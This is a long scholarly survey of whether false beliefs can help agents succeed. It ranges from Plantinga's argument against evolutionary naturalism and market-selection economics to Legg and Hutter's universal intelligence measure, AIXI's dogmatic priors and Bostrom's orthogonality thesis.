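In the cases so far, error helps because accuracy is costly or because some mistakes matter more than others. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued that errors could also cancel each other out, and he used this against naturalism, the view that there are no gods or other supernatural beings. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, he explains that he has no objection to the idea that humans evolved if God exists. His target is the combination of evolution with naturalism. (The philosopher John Danaher has since used the argument in a discussion of machine intelligence.)

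The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Selection acts on what animals do, so it affects their beliefs only through their behaviour.
2. Any useful behaviour could come from many combinations of beliefs and desires, and the beliefs in very many of these are false.
3. So if evolution and naturalism are both true, the probability that our faculties give us mostly true beliefs is either low or impossible to estimate.
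4. Anyone who accepts both therefore has a reason to doubt all their beliefs, including these two.

Plantinga illustrates the second step with a prehistoric man called Paul, who runs away from a tiger and survives. Perhaps he wants to pet the tiger and believes the best way to do so is to run away from it. Or perhaps he thinks the tiger is the starting signal for a 1,600-metre race he wants to win. In each case, a false belief and an odd desire together make him run from the tiger.

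Paul never gets what he wants, whether that is to pet the tiger or to win a race, so his case is not an example of means-end success. He survives because he fails, like Harry, who missed the plane that crashed. So even if evolution had filled the world with people like Paul, that would show only that fitness doesn't require true beliefs.

### Changing one thing at a time

Plantinga's conclusion is about the faculties that produce beliefs, so one lucky escape by Paul is not enough to support it. Those faculties must keep producing errors that cancel each other out as Paul's circumstances change.

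If Paul the runner meets a tiger on the track ahead of him, he will run towards it. If the tiger is behind him, he will stop after 1,600 metres even if it is still chasing him. Paul the tiger-lover will run away even when the tiger hasn't noticed him and he should keep still. If he believes that running away is the way to pet anything, he will also run away from his children.

We could repair the story by having Paul believe that the best way to pet a tiger is to do whatever keeps him furthest from its teeth. He would then do the right thing every time. But to act on this one false belief, he would need many true ones about where the tiger is, whether it has seen him and which paths are open.

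Law (2009), in *Plantinga's Belief-Cum-Desire Argument Refuted*, applies the test to ways of reasoning. A person might always expect the opposite of what experience suggests. He has seen that people who eat live and people who don't eat die, so he concludes that eating will kill him. If he also wants to die, he will eat, and the two errors cancel. But he has also seen that people who hunt get food, so he concludes that hunting will leave him with none. He wants food because he thinks it will kill him, so he doesn't hunt, and he starves.

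Giving him a normal desire to live doesn't help. He would then want to avoid food, and would go hunting because he thinks hunting is how to avoid it. He would come home with a deer and refuse to eat it. One backward desire can correct one backward inference but not two in a row, and people need different numbers of inferences for different tasks.

Law raises the same problem for perception. He imagines someone who has to walk along a narrow ledge and leap over a snake to reach food, but who believes that a little man will give a "tickle stick" to anyone who walks along a white line and jumps after 15 seconds. That belief might get the person to the food once. If the food is on the far side of a chasm next time, the same belief will send the person into the chasm.

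Some false beliefs pass the test. In the umbrella example, Quentin had the wrong credence in rain but made the same choices as Paula. His desires systematically cancelled the error because they differed from hers by exactly the right amount in each kind of weather. But Quentin was right about everything else, including what umbrellas do. His desires also had to match the ratio between the true probability of rain and his credence, so whatever gave him those desires had to be sensitive to the true probability.

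Plantinga has a better example of his own, which Fitelson and Sober (1998) discuss in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*. In it, people believe "that is a witch-tree" instead of "that is a tree". They could still climb the tree, burn it or shelter under it just as well. If all their beliefs contained a similar mistake, every one would be false, but they would still reach their goals.

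Changing the goal makes no difference here, unless the new goal has to do with witches. But people succeed because there is a tree where they think there is one, and their belief about the witch, like Fresnel's belief in the ether, doesn't contribute to that success. The example shows that an agent can succeed at almost every practical goal while being wrong about what things fundamentally are. It doesn't show that the agent can succeed while being wrong about where things are or what they do.

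### What selection has to work with

Fitelson and Sober mainly object that Plantinga counts every combination of beliefs and desires we can imagine, when selection can only act on variants that actually occur. Machine guns would help zebras fend off lions, for example, but zebras didn't evolve them because that variant never occurred. To show that false but useful belief systems were as likely to evolve as true ones, Plantinga would have to show that the false ones were available to our ancestors. Law adds that the easiest way to evolve a mechanism that harmlessly shifts the apparent position of everything would be to evolve an accurate one first and then scramble its output. Selection wouldn't favor the scrambling, because it would bring no benefit.

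Fitelson and Sober also object to asking whether our faculties are reliable in general. Evolution might well have made people good at judging practical matters that affect survival, and worse at philosophy, theology and theoretical science. Plantinga answered them in *Probability and defeaters* (2003). He conceded an error in a preliminary argument that evolution and naturalism are probably not both true, but maintained that the error did not affect his main argument.

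Law (2012) offers another reply in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief*. He argues that if a belief's content is tied by definition to the behaviour it goes with, selection will favour true beliefs even if their content causes nothing. If Paul avoids tigers in every situation, in whatever way the situation requires, we have little reason to say he believes tigers are good to pet. Like Davidson's and Dennett's arguments, this reply depends on its theory of belief.

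In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, Wilkins and Griffiths think Stich's slogan rests on a confusion. Some frogs signal by waving a leg. Two rival explanations are that this evolved because it is quiet, and so doesn't attract predators, or because other frogs can see it beside a noisy stream. But it makes no sense to ask whether leg-waving evolved because it works beside noisy streams or because it increases fitness, since working there is how it increases fitness. In the same way, an animal might increase its fitness by having true beliefs.

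Wilkins and Griffiths argue that brains are for finding out what is true. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its oxygen, so it must do something valuable. On their view, animals get as much relevant truth as their resources allow and tolerate no more error than they must. Even the jumpy mouse fits this description, since its alarm is useful only because cats set it off.

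Boucher accepts all this but denies that it makes our beliefs mostly true. The purpose of a sperm is to fertilise an egg, but hardly any sperm do. Similarly, the purpose of the mouse's alarm may be to detect cats, even though it is wrong 95 per cent of the time. He is right that something can have a purpose without reliably achieving it. Wilkins and Griffiths have shown that success depends on a connection between beliefs and facts, but the connection can be loose enough that most of an animal's beliefs on some subject are false.

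Another question is how close to the truth a belief has to be. Most people think of a table as solid, while physicists describe it as mostly empty space. Van Eyghen and Bennett suggest that Wilkins and Griffiths should therefore claim only that selection favours approximately true beliefs, and they note that nobody has said how approximate is good enough. The answer probably depends on what the animal uses the belief for.

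### When confidence itself helps

All these replies assume that beliefs help or harm an animal by guiding what it does. Some beliefs may help in other ways. In their 2009 review, *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett distinguish false beliefs caused by a breakdown in the mind from those that arise when it is working normally. Among the second kind, they single out positive illusions, such as people's tendency to overrate their own abilities and prospects, and argue that these evolved because they are themselves useful. Boucher thinks positive illusions are a hard case for Wilkins and Griffiths, because a high opinion of yourself gives you confidence whether or not it is true.

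In 2011 Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published a model of how overconfidence might evolve. Two animals want something worth r. If only one claims it, that animal gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one gets the prize. Neither can be sure which is stronger, and each claims the prize only if it believes it is the stronger one. Johnson and Fowler found that selection favours overconfident animals when r is large enough compared with c.

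A simplified case shows why. Suppose you are the weaker animal, and there is a probability q that your rival misjudges you and backs off. If you claim the prize, you win r with probability q and lose c otherwise, so it is worth claiming when

q × r > (1 − q) × c.

If rivals back off a quarter of the time, a weaker animal gains on average by claiming a prize worth more than three times the harm it would suffer in a fight. An accurate animal would never make the claim, because it knows that it is weaker, but an overconfident one would. If rivals never misjudged anyone, they would never back off from a weaker animal, and the overconfident animal would only get into fights that it loses.

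But the accurate animal loses out only because, in the model, it can't claim anything unless it thinks it is stronger. An animal that knew it was weaker, and also knew how often rivals back off, could work out that the claim was worth making, as with the mouse's threshold. *Evolving beliefs*, McKay and Dennett's answer to their critics, reports that Johnson, and separately the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss, have argued that false beliefs may produce useful behaviour more effectively than cautious rules for acting. That may be true of animals that can't easily learn or follow such rules.

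Motivation may work similarly. Suppose a writer values publishing a novel at 100 and the effort of finishing it at 5. If the chance of publication is 10 per cent, finishing is worth 10 on average, which is more than the effort, so the writer should finish. But many people can't keep going on a 10 per cent chance. A writer who wrongly thinks the chance is 60 per cent may finish the book, because the false belief makes up for weak motivation. A writer who could keep going on a 10 per cent chance would do as well with the true figure.

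Persuading others is different, because a belief can then change the odds of success as well as the decision to act. Suppose a prize is worth 2 and a fight, which the weaker animal would lose, costs it 1. If rivals back off a quarter of the time, the weaker animal loses 0.25 on average by claiming the prize. Now suppose it sincerely believes it is stronger, so it stands taller and rivals back off half the time. It then gains 0.5 on average. An animal that knows it is weaker and can't fake the posture can't get the same result by changing its threshold for acting.

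*The Truth and Instrumental Rationality* gives an example with people. You have to cross a river on stepping stones and look calm afterwards, so that five frightened companions will follow. As you set out, you realise that one of the stones is a person struggling to stay above water, who will probably drown if everyone steps on them. Suppose you decide that crossing is still the best way to save lives. You would find it easier to look calm if you hadn't noticed the person.

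A belief can also simply make someone happy. *In Defence of False Beliefs* compares Gina, who believes that a kindly being called Galactus watches over her, with Lucius, who doesn't. They make nearly the same decisions, but she is happier. One commenter objects that an invented example proves nothing about real believers, who also have to deal with doubt. Even if someone like Gina could exist, her happiness doesn't come from choosing actions that bring it about, so it is closer to good luck than to success in reaching a goal.

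### A human weakness or a general fact?

People disagree about how far these examples apply to agents in general. On one view, they come from the way human minds happen to work. An agent could have one part that predicts the result of each action and another that picks the action with the best predicted result. False information in the first part would only make the choice worse. The agent wouldn't need to feel hopeful to keep working, and it could look confident without being confident. If it needed to be cautious about cats, it could run from things it judged probably harmless.

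This seems right about motivation, but some of the other examples depend less on being human. For any agent with limited memory and time, a crude alarm may use less of both than an accurate credence. And if others can read an agent's beliefs, those beliefs will affect what the others do, whatever the agent is made of.

Suppose a fight does more harm (c) than the prize is worth (r). A stronger rival gets r − c by fighting, which is less than zero, so it would rather back off than face an animal that is certain to fight. If the rival can see that the weaker animal firmly believes it will win, the rival should back off even though it knows this belief is false.

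The false belief works here because it guarantees that the animal will fight. An agent that could commit itself to fighting in some other way, and show its rival that it had, could get the prize while knowing that it was weaker. If it can't do this, it may gain from the false belief, as long as it doesn't meet another like itself. Two evenly matched animals that are both sure of winning will fight every time, and each will lose c − r/2 on average.

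## When competition and experience correct false beliefs: economics from 1956 to 2006

Overconfident animals get hurt in fights, and overconfident traders lose money, usually to someone with a better forecast. In the 1950s economists began to argue that markets therefore eliminate false beliefs, much as natural selection eliminates slow zebras.

Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace the idea to Armen Alchian, who wrote in 1950 that firms survive by making profits, whatever their managers think. Milton Friedman used a similar argument in 1953 to defend treating firms as if they knew how to maximise profits. Firms that come close to maximising profits have money to expand, and the others shrink. In the 1960s Paul Cootner and Eugene Fama applied the argument to investors. People who forecast share prices better than average get richer, so their forecasts have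 more and more influence on prices.

Alchian was more careful than many who cited him. He compared business to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". Competition can only favour a true belief that somebody already holds, so if every shipping firm in a port uses the same faulty chart, the chart won't put any of them out of business.

### Betting everything, again and again

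In one case, we can calculate exactly how much a false belief costs. The case comes from the engineer John Kelly, who was trying to work out what information is worth to a gambler.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and a bookmaker pays even money on both sides. Ada's credence in heads is 0.6, so before every toss she puts 60 per cent of her wealth on heads and 40 per cent on tails. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.2 and tails by 0.8. Bruno's credence is 0.7, so he puts 70 per cent on heads and 30 per cent on tails. Heads multiplies his wealth by 1.4 and tails by 0.6. Neither changes their credence as the tosses go on.

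Because wealth multiplies from one bet to the next, its logarithm adds up. For someone who puts a share c on heads, the logarithm grows on average by

0.6 × ln(2c) + 0.4 × ln(2(1 − c))

per bet. This is about 0.020 for Ada and −0.002 for Bruno. Ada's wealth typically grows by about 2 per cent a bet. Bruno's slowly shrinks, even though he is right that heads is more likely.

If the true probability is p, the difference between an accurate bettor's growth and that of a bettor with credence c is

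D = p × ln(p/c) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − c)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a set of credences is from the true probabilities. It is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. (With more than two outcomes, there is one term for each.) The odds have dropped out of the formula. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, showed that as long as the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler who wants the fastest growth should ignore the posted odds and bet in proportion to the true probabilities. For Bruno,

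D = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) = −0.0925 + 0.1151 ≈ 0.023.

After 1,000 bets, his wealth is typically about e⁻²³ times Ada's, which is less than a billionth.

This takes a while to show. Bruno still has a 13 per cent chance of being ahead of Ada after 100 bets, but less than a one in a thousand chance after 1,000. Someone certain of heads does much worse than Bruno, because they bet everything and lose it all the first time the coin lands tails.

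The result depends on reinvesting. Kelly imagines a gambler whose wife lets him bet only one dollar a week. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected payoff. Ada and Bruno would then both bet on heads every week and do equally well. As with the umbrella, a wrong credence does harm in this case only if it is on the wrong side of a threshold. When Bruno reinvests, his error ruins him because the size of his bets depends on his exact credence and each loss leaves him with less to bet next time.

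### Prices that behave like credences

In a market, traders bet against each other instead of a bookmaker, and their bets set the odds. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, work through the case in which everyone saves the same share of their wealth and bets the rest as Ada and Bruno do. The price of a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads is then the average of the traders' credences, weighted by their wealth.

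If Ada and Bruno start with equal wealth, the price is 0.65. After heads, Ada has 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or 46 per cent, of the money. After tails, she has 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or 57 per cent. Her share matches the credence that a careful reasoner, initially divided evenly between "the probability is 0.6" and "the probability is 0.7", would give to 0.6 after seeing the toss. So the price changes as that reasoner's credence in heads would, and it ends up at 0.6, although neither trader has learned anything.

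The price can't end up more accurate than the best trader, and it may get worse over time. Suppose the only traders have credences of 0.5 and 0.7 and equal wealth, and the true probability is 0.6. The price starts at 0.6 because their errors cancel. But the divergence is 0.020 for the first trader and 0.023 for the second, so the first eventually takes nearly all the money and the price drifts to 0.5. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes this criticism of market selection in general. As wealth shifts to the single most accurate trader, the price loses whatever accuracy it gained from people being wrong in opposite directions.

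### Why accurate traders can lose, and when they can't

Few people bet exactly in proportion to their credences. In 1992 Blume and Easley showed that if everyone saves at the same rate, the winners are those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, as Ada does. If nobody does this, the most accurate trader may lose.

This example uses formulas from *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008). Suppose two people bet on the same coin at even money, but are more afraid of being poor than Ada is. (Their utility from spending an amount x is −1/x, where Ada's is ln x.) The bettor with accurate beliefs puts only 55 per cent of each bet on heads. The other has a credence of 0.69 in heads, but the same caution lowers the share on heads to 60 per cent, which is the best share for growth. If both save at the same rate, the mistaken bettor's wealth grows about 0.5 per cent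 faster per bet. The false belief makes up for caution that would otherwise slow growth, as the writer's false hope made up for weak motivation.

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save, and this reverses the result. He proved that among traders who are equally patient, those who predict accurately become the richest and drive out those who don't. The two cautious bettors show why saving matters. Suppose each of them values a unit of utility in the next round at 0.96 of a unit now:

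| | Credence in heads | Share of each bet on heads | Share of wealth saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate bettor | 0.60 | 55% | 97.5% |
| Mistaken bettor | 0.69 | 60% | 96.1% |

The mistaken bettor expects to win more, so feels less need to save and spends more. After each round of spending, the accurate bettor has about 1.5 per cent more left to bet with, which more than makes up for the 0.5 per cent lost by hedging.

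Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found a more general condition under which only patience and beliefs determine who survives, and attitudes to risk make no difference. The condition is that the allocation of goods is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can be made better off, by their own judgment, without making someone else worse off. Complete markets, in which people can trade on anything that might happen, produce such allocations. The proof also assumes that the total amount of goods stays within fixed limits. In an economy that grows or shrinks fast enough, attitudes to risk can matter too.

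This happens because people sell what they think they won't need. Many sequences of 1,000 tosses include about 600 heads, and Bruno thinks each one is billions of times less likely than Ada does. He gladly sells her nearly everything he would own if one of those sequences occurred, in exchange for owning more if there are 700 heads. One of those sequences does occur, and he is left with very little.

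Learning helps traders survive competition, but it may not be enough. Blume and Easley found that competition favours people who update on evidence and started with some credence in the truth. Among these, it favours those with less to learn. Suppose that two horses in a three-horse race have equal chances. One trader assumes this and has only one probability to estimate, while another has to estimate two. Both eventually learn the right answer, but the second trader is ruined because they learn it more slowly. Their wealth relative to the first trader's falls roughly tenfold every time the number of races goes up a hundredfold. If the two horses had slightly different chances, the first trader would never learn this and would be ruined instead.

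### Patience, saving and the bets nobody can make

Patience can make up for error because patient people save more. For the coin, Blume and Easley's measure of who survives is

ln(discount factor) − D,

where the discount factor is how much a trader values utility in the next period compared with utility now. An accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.95 scores −0.051. A trader with Bruno's credence and a discount factor of 0.98 scores −0.020 − 0.023 = −0.043. The second trader is further from the truth but ends up with nearly everything, and the price settles at 0.7.

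The accurate trader in this example hasn't failed, because they wanted to spend money now rather than later and did so. Some firms also reach their goals without surviving. Dutta and Radner showed in 1999 that a firm which maximises the expected value of the dividends it pays its owners is almost certain to go bankrupt eventually, because it pays out so much that a long enough run of losses will use up what remains. So market selection, like natural selection, is at best a rough guide to who is good at reaching their goals.

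People with false beliefs can also end up richer than people with true ones when markets are incomplete, even if everyone is equally patient. Blume and Easley's 2008 survey gives an example with a single asset that doubles the money put into it. One trader knows this, while another believes that it triples the money and never learns otherwise. They have the same tastes, which lead them to save more when they expect a higher return. The accurate trader saves a quarter of their wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths. Both get back twice what they saved, so each period the accurate trader's wealth halves while the optimist's falls by only a quarter. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has less than 2 per cent of their combined wealth after ten periods.

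The accurate trader knows that the optimist is wrong but cannot bet on it, because only the asset itself is for sale. In a similar economy where people could bet on the return, the optimist would lose everything. Pessimism can have the same effect. *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley 2002), an early draft of the 2006 paper, explains that people with different tastes might save more because they expect a low return.

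The optimist ends up richer, but saves too much by their own standards. Someone with the same tastes who knew the true return would have saved a quarter and spent more at the start.

### Noise traders

Around 1990 a group of economists argued that people with false beliefs might do well even in ordinary financial markets. They called these people noise traders, for treating noise as information.

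De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1989), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, described how noise traders can protect themselves from better-informed traders by being unpredictable. Suppose you know that a share is worth 100 and you buy it at 90. Next month, noise traders become more pessimistic and push the price down to 70. If you have to sell then, you lose 20 even though you were right about its value. Informed traders who anticipate this will bet less against the noise traders, so prices can stay wrong. The noise traders also earn higher returns on average, in part because they take more of the risk they create.

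High average returns don't ensure survival, though, as Ada and Bruno show. Bruno's wealth rises by an average of 8 per cent per bet, since 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.08, while Ada's rises by 4 per cent. He still almost always ends up far behind her, because his high average comes from a few outcomes in which he becomes extremely rich.

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues examined directly whether noise traders survive in a second paper, *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991). The noise traders in their model misjudge how much returns vary, yet they can come to hold most of the wealth with a probability close to one, provided they don't affect prices. Blume and Easley object to this condition because, if noise traders held most of the wealth, their beliefs would set prices, and accurate traders could then profit from the errors.

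De Long and colleagues also argued that noise traders could thrive as a group even if each was likely to do badly, because a lucky few would get very rich. Blume and Easley reply that this works only with an infinite number of traders. If a crowd of Brunos each bet on their own coin, some of their coins would have to land heads about 78 per cent of the time for the crowd's average wealth after 1,000 bets to come near what the 8 per cent figure implies. Each Bruno has less than a one in 10³⁰ chance of being that lucky, so no real crowd would contain one who was. The reply seems right about luck within a group, but it relies on a simplified model without market-wide risk, so it doesn't rule out other ways for noise traders to last.

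### Errors about what nobody tries

Bruno could have corrected his credence by counting heads, but experience can't correct an error this way if the error stops people from getting the relevant experience.

A farmer grows barley, which pays 0.5 a year. The farmer has never grown beans and wrongly thinks they would pay 0.1, so the farmer keeps growing barley and never discovers the error. If beans would really pay 0.45, the error is harmless, because barley is still the better crop. If beans would pay 0.7, the error costs the farmer 0.2 every year.

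The opposite error doesn't last. A farmer who thought beans would pay 0.9 would plant them, get 0.7 or 0.45, and know by the next spring that the belief was false. Experience therefore corrects overly optimistic beliefs much better than overly pessimistic ones.

A farmer who isn't certain might try beans just to find out. Suppose the farmer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that beans pay 0.7 and a 99 per cent chance that they pay 0.1. A one-year trial would probably lose 0.4, but it might gain 0.2 in that year and every year after. Over n years, it is worth trying if

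0.01 × 0.2 × n > 0.99 × 0.4,

which means n has to be more than 198. A farmer with thirty years left is right, given those credences, to stick with barley. In a village of 100 farmers who shared their results, a trial by one of them would be worth it within three years. But if the farmer gave no credence at all to beans being better, no amount of time would be enough, and there are priors that would stop even an ideal agent from ever exploring.

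In game theory, the untried option is often a move that other people would react to. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, named a situation in which everyone does the best they can given their beliefs about what others will do, and those beliefs are right about everything that actually happens. They may be wrong about how people would respond to moves that nobody makes. Repeating the game doesn't correct these errors, because nobody sees anything that contradicts their beliefs.

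*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives an example about patents. An international agency decides whether two countries should grant monopolies to a foreign investor. Under a monopoly, each unit of investment is worth 1 to the country and 2 to the investor. Under competition, it is worth 3 to the country and 1 to the investor. The agency tells both countries to grant monopolies. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor puts everything into the other country.

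The agency's economists find that in every recorded case, a country without monopolies got no investment. But if both countries refused monopolies, the investor would still invest, because a return of 1 is better than nothing. The total benefit per country would be 4 instead of the usual 3. The policy is therefore a mistake, even though the agency has accurate data and draws a sensible conclusion from it.

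Fudenberg and Levine contrast this with a ruler who takes one of a peasant's four sacks of corn in peacetime and all four in wartime. An adviser notices that the high tax brings in four times as much and recommends charging it every year. The peasant stops planting and eats the seed corn instead, and the ruler's income falls to zero. The ruler's false belief is also about a policy nobody had tried, but the ruler tries it and soon discovers the error.

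The agency could discover its mistake without an experiment if it knew what the investor wanted, because it could then work out that the investor would accept 1 if no country offered 2. True background beliefs can therefore partly replace experience by letting people predict the results of things they have never done, which they can't do from a record of past events alone, however accurate.

Patience also helps, since people who care about the future have more reason to experiment. But Fudenberg and Levine found that even very patient players may learn only about moves one step away from what they normally do. A shopkeeper who tries a price cut learns how a rival responds. If the cut loses money, the shopkeeper reverses it and may stay wrong for years about how the rival would have responded to a second cut.

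## Intelligence defined as reaching goals, 2007 to 2015

The barley farmer and the shopkeeper could stay wrong for years because each needed to succeed at only one thing. In the 2000s, computer scientists began to define intelligence by a harder standard, which requires an agent to do well in many situations it has never met. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this phrase into a formula that applies to any agent, whether a fly, a person or a program.

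### Adding up reward over every environment

An environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a game or a whole world. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. For example, someone might toss two coins and pay the agent if it guesses how many land heads. The agent's only goal is to get as much reward as it can, but this can stand for almost any goal, because the environment determines what earns reward. The agent's intelligence is

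Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent's policy and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter sum over every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward can't exceed 1.

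Suppose one environment takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 10. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. Raising the expected reward from 0.50 to 0.51 in the 3-bit environment adds 0.00125 to the agent's score, which is more than the 0.00098 added by raising it from 0 to 1 in the 10-bit environment. The chess computer Deep Blue therefore scores very low, because the only environment in which it performs well is fairly complicated.

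Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think an intelligent agent prefers the simplest explanation of what it has seen. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits those numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The disagreement matters because the weights act as a prior. Whatever the real world is like, the highest-scoring policy is the one an agent would choose if its credence in each environment matched that environment's weight.

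The formula has no term for belief. Legg and Hutter don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an impossibly large table of ready-made responses, as long as it gets results. For them, understanding also matters only if it improves performance.

An agent can't get a high score just by starting with true beliefs, because what is true in one environment is false in another. Suppose there are two equally weighted environments, one where only a red button gives a reward and one where only a green button does. Each allows 100 presses, and each rewarded press adds up to 0.01 to the score. An agent that always presses red averages 0.5. An agent that tries red and switches if it gets nothing scores 1 in the red environment and 0.99 in the green one, an average of 0.995. Its presses after the first must depend on which environment it is in, but it doesn't need to know why either button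 gives a reward.

Other environments require more of the agent. In one, the agent gets a reward only when it does something different from last time, so it has to remember its last action. In another, it gets a small reward for resting at the bottom of a slide and none for climbing, but a much larger one for sliding back down, so it has to look two steps ahead.

Even so, an agent with a very high score could be wrong about most of the environment it is in. Legg and Hutter point out that an incorrect hypothesis may be optimal if its errors have no effect on reward. Suppose a screen beside the buttons shows an intricate pattern unrelated to which button gives a reward. An agent loses nothing by misunderstanding the pattern. But the sum also includes environments in which the same pattern shows which button to press, and an agent that could never understand it would lose reward there. Scoring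 agents across many environments therefore favours the ability to learn more than existing knowledge.

An agent can also be wrong on a particular occasion and still score highly. Legg and Hutter imagine someone who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" You soon learn that you get the note if you answer "yes". In the thirteenth round, the evidence supports your belief that "yes" will win the note, but the belief is false, and the questioner shoots and kills you for answering "yes". Legg and Hutter still consider "yes" the intelligent answer. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and live, but only by luck.

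### AIXI and the fear of hell

Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. It starts with some credence in every program that might describe its environment, and more in the shorter ones. As observations come in, it drops the programs that don't fit them. It then works out how much reward each course of action would bring according to the remaining programs, and takes the first step of the best course. Suppose only two programs are left, a 3-bit one in which pressing red brings a reward and a 5-bit one in which pressing green does. AIXI's credences are then 0.8 and 0.2, so it presses red.

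No real computer could carry out AIXI's calculations or work out an agent's exact intelligence score, but Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the score into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

AIXI seems to succeed by forming accurate beliefs, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that this success depends heavily on its prior. AIXI learns to predict the results of its actions, but it generally doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. Leike and Hutter used this to construct what they call a dogmatic prior.

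A dogmatic prior can be built around any policy that a computer could follow, such as always pulling the left of two levers. An agent with this prior is nearly certain that the world will behave normally while it follows the policy, but that it will never get any reward again once it does anything else. Leike and Hutter call this punishment "hell". Suppose the left lever brings a fifth of the greatest possible reward and the right lever would bring all of it. If AIXI's credence in hell is 10/11, it expects at most 1/11, or about 0.09, from trying the right lever and 0.2 from staying with the left, so it stays with the left. Each pull of the left lever has the same result whether or not hell exists, so AIXI's credence in hell never changes. Like the farmer who never planted beans, it never discovers that the alternative is better, even though it gives some credence to every possible environment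 and reasons perfectly.

AIXI can even do worse than chance. Random guessing would get half the digits right in a sequence of 0s and 1s, but with a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI will follow a policy that correctly predicts only every third digit. It may be able to tell which digit is coming, but it gives the wrong answer because it believes that the right one would put it in a state where it never receives reward again.

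Leike and Hutter's proof treats the agent's whole prior as one possible environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gets the same result without this step, by pairing every environment with another that behaves identically until the agent deviates from its policy.

Whether a dogmatic prior counts as a bad one depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language we use to describe environments. A description that is short in one language may be long in another. The wrong language adds only a limited number of mistakes if the agent just has to predict what comes next, but an agent that also has to act may never recover from its first mistake. Suppose that in some environment one first action leads to hell, where the reward is always zero, and another leads to the maximum reward forever, and that our language gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the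 weight. Any policy that starts with the first action then scores less than 0.001, and any policy that starts with the second scores more than 0.999, whatever it does later. We can get weights like these by making the descriptions of all other environments about ten bits longer, which is little more than one typed character.

An AIXI built with one language can therefore score close to the minimum when we measure it with another. There is even a language in which doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy.

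Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that scores depend on the reference machine, but expected that switching between simple ones would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter don't refute this, since they consider the machines in their proofs unnatural, but they knew of no successful way to define a natural one. Even if we include every environment, we have to decide which ones count most, because for every policy, however foolish, some environment rewards it and punishes the alternatives. For the score to measure how well an agent would do in our world, the weights have to reflect our world reasonably well.

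AIXI could correct its false beliefs by exploring more, but this might make it less successful. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp that explores enough that, on average over time, it eventually does about as well as it still can in any computable environment, whatever its prior. To do this, it has to try actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, where even the best policy may gain almost nothing. Exploration is safer in environments where the agent can always recover from its mistakes.

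### Bostrom's definition and beliefs that motivate

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a verbal definition that mentions what goes on inside the agent. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This requires some accuracy, because nobody can be skilled at prediction if most of their predictions are wrong. Bostrom also thinks a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the true instrumental reasons for its actions.

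But the agent needs to be accurate only about things that affect its plans. Bostrom notes that information that will never change a decision has no value to an agent that doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. An agent with inconsistent credences can lose money to a bookmaker, but it loses little if it never bets. An agent with reliable advisers may not need to know much itself. Bostrom's most extreme example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and digests part of its own brain.

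Bostrom used this definition to state the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. For example, a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and want only to make paperclips. The philosopher John Danaher discusses an objection to this in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), the first part of his review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He calls it the motivating belief objection:

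1. Some true beliefs necessarily motivate anyone who holds them. Perhaps nobody could really believe that cruelty is wrong without wanting to avoid it.
2. More intelligent agents have more true beliefs.
3. So a sufficiently intelligent agent must have certain goals, and can't have certain others.

If this is right, a superintelligent machine might be bound to behave morally. David Hume would have rejected the objection, because he held that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. Bostrom argues that his thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, for any of three reasons:

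- An agent might have desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do.
- High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it.
- It might be possible to build a highly intelligent system so alien that it has nothing like beliefs or desires.

Bostrom adds that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational about means and ends in every domain.

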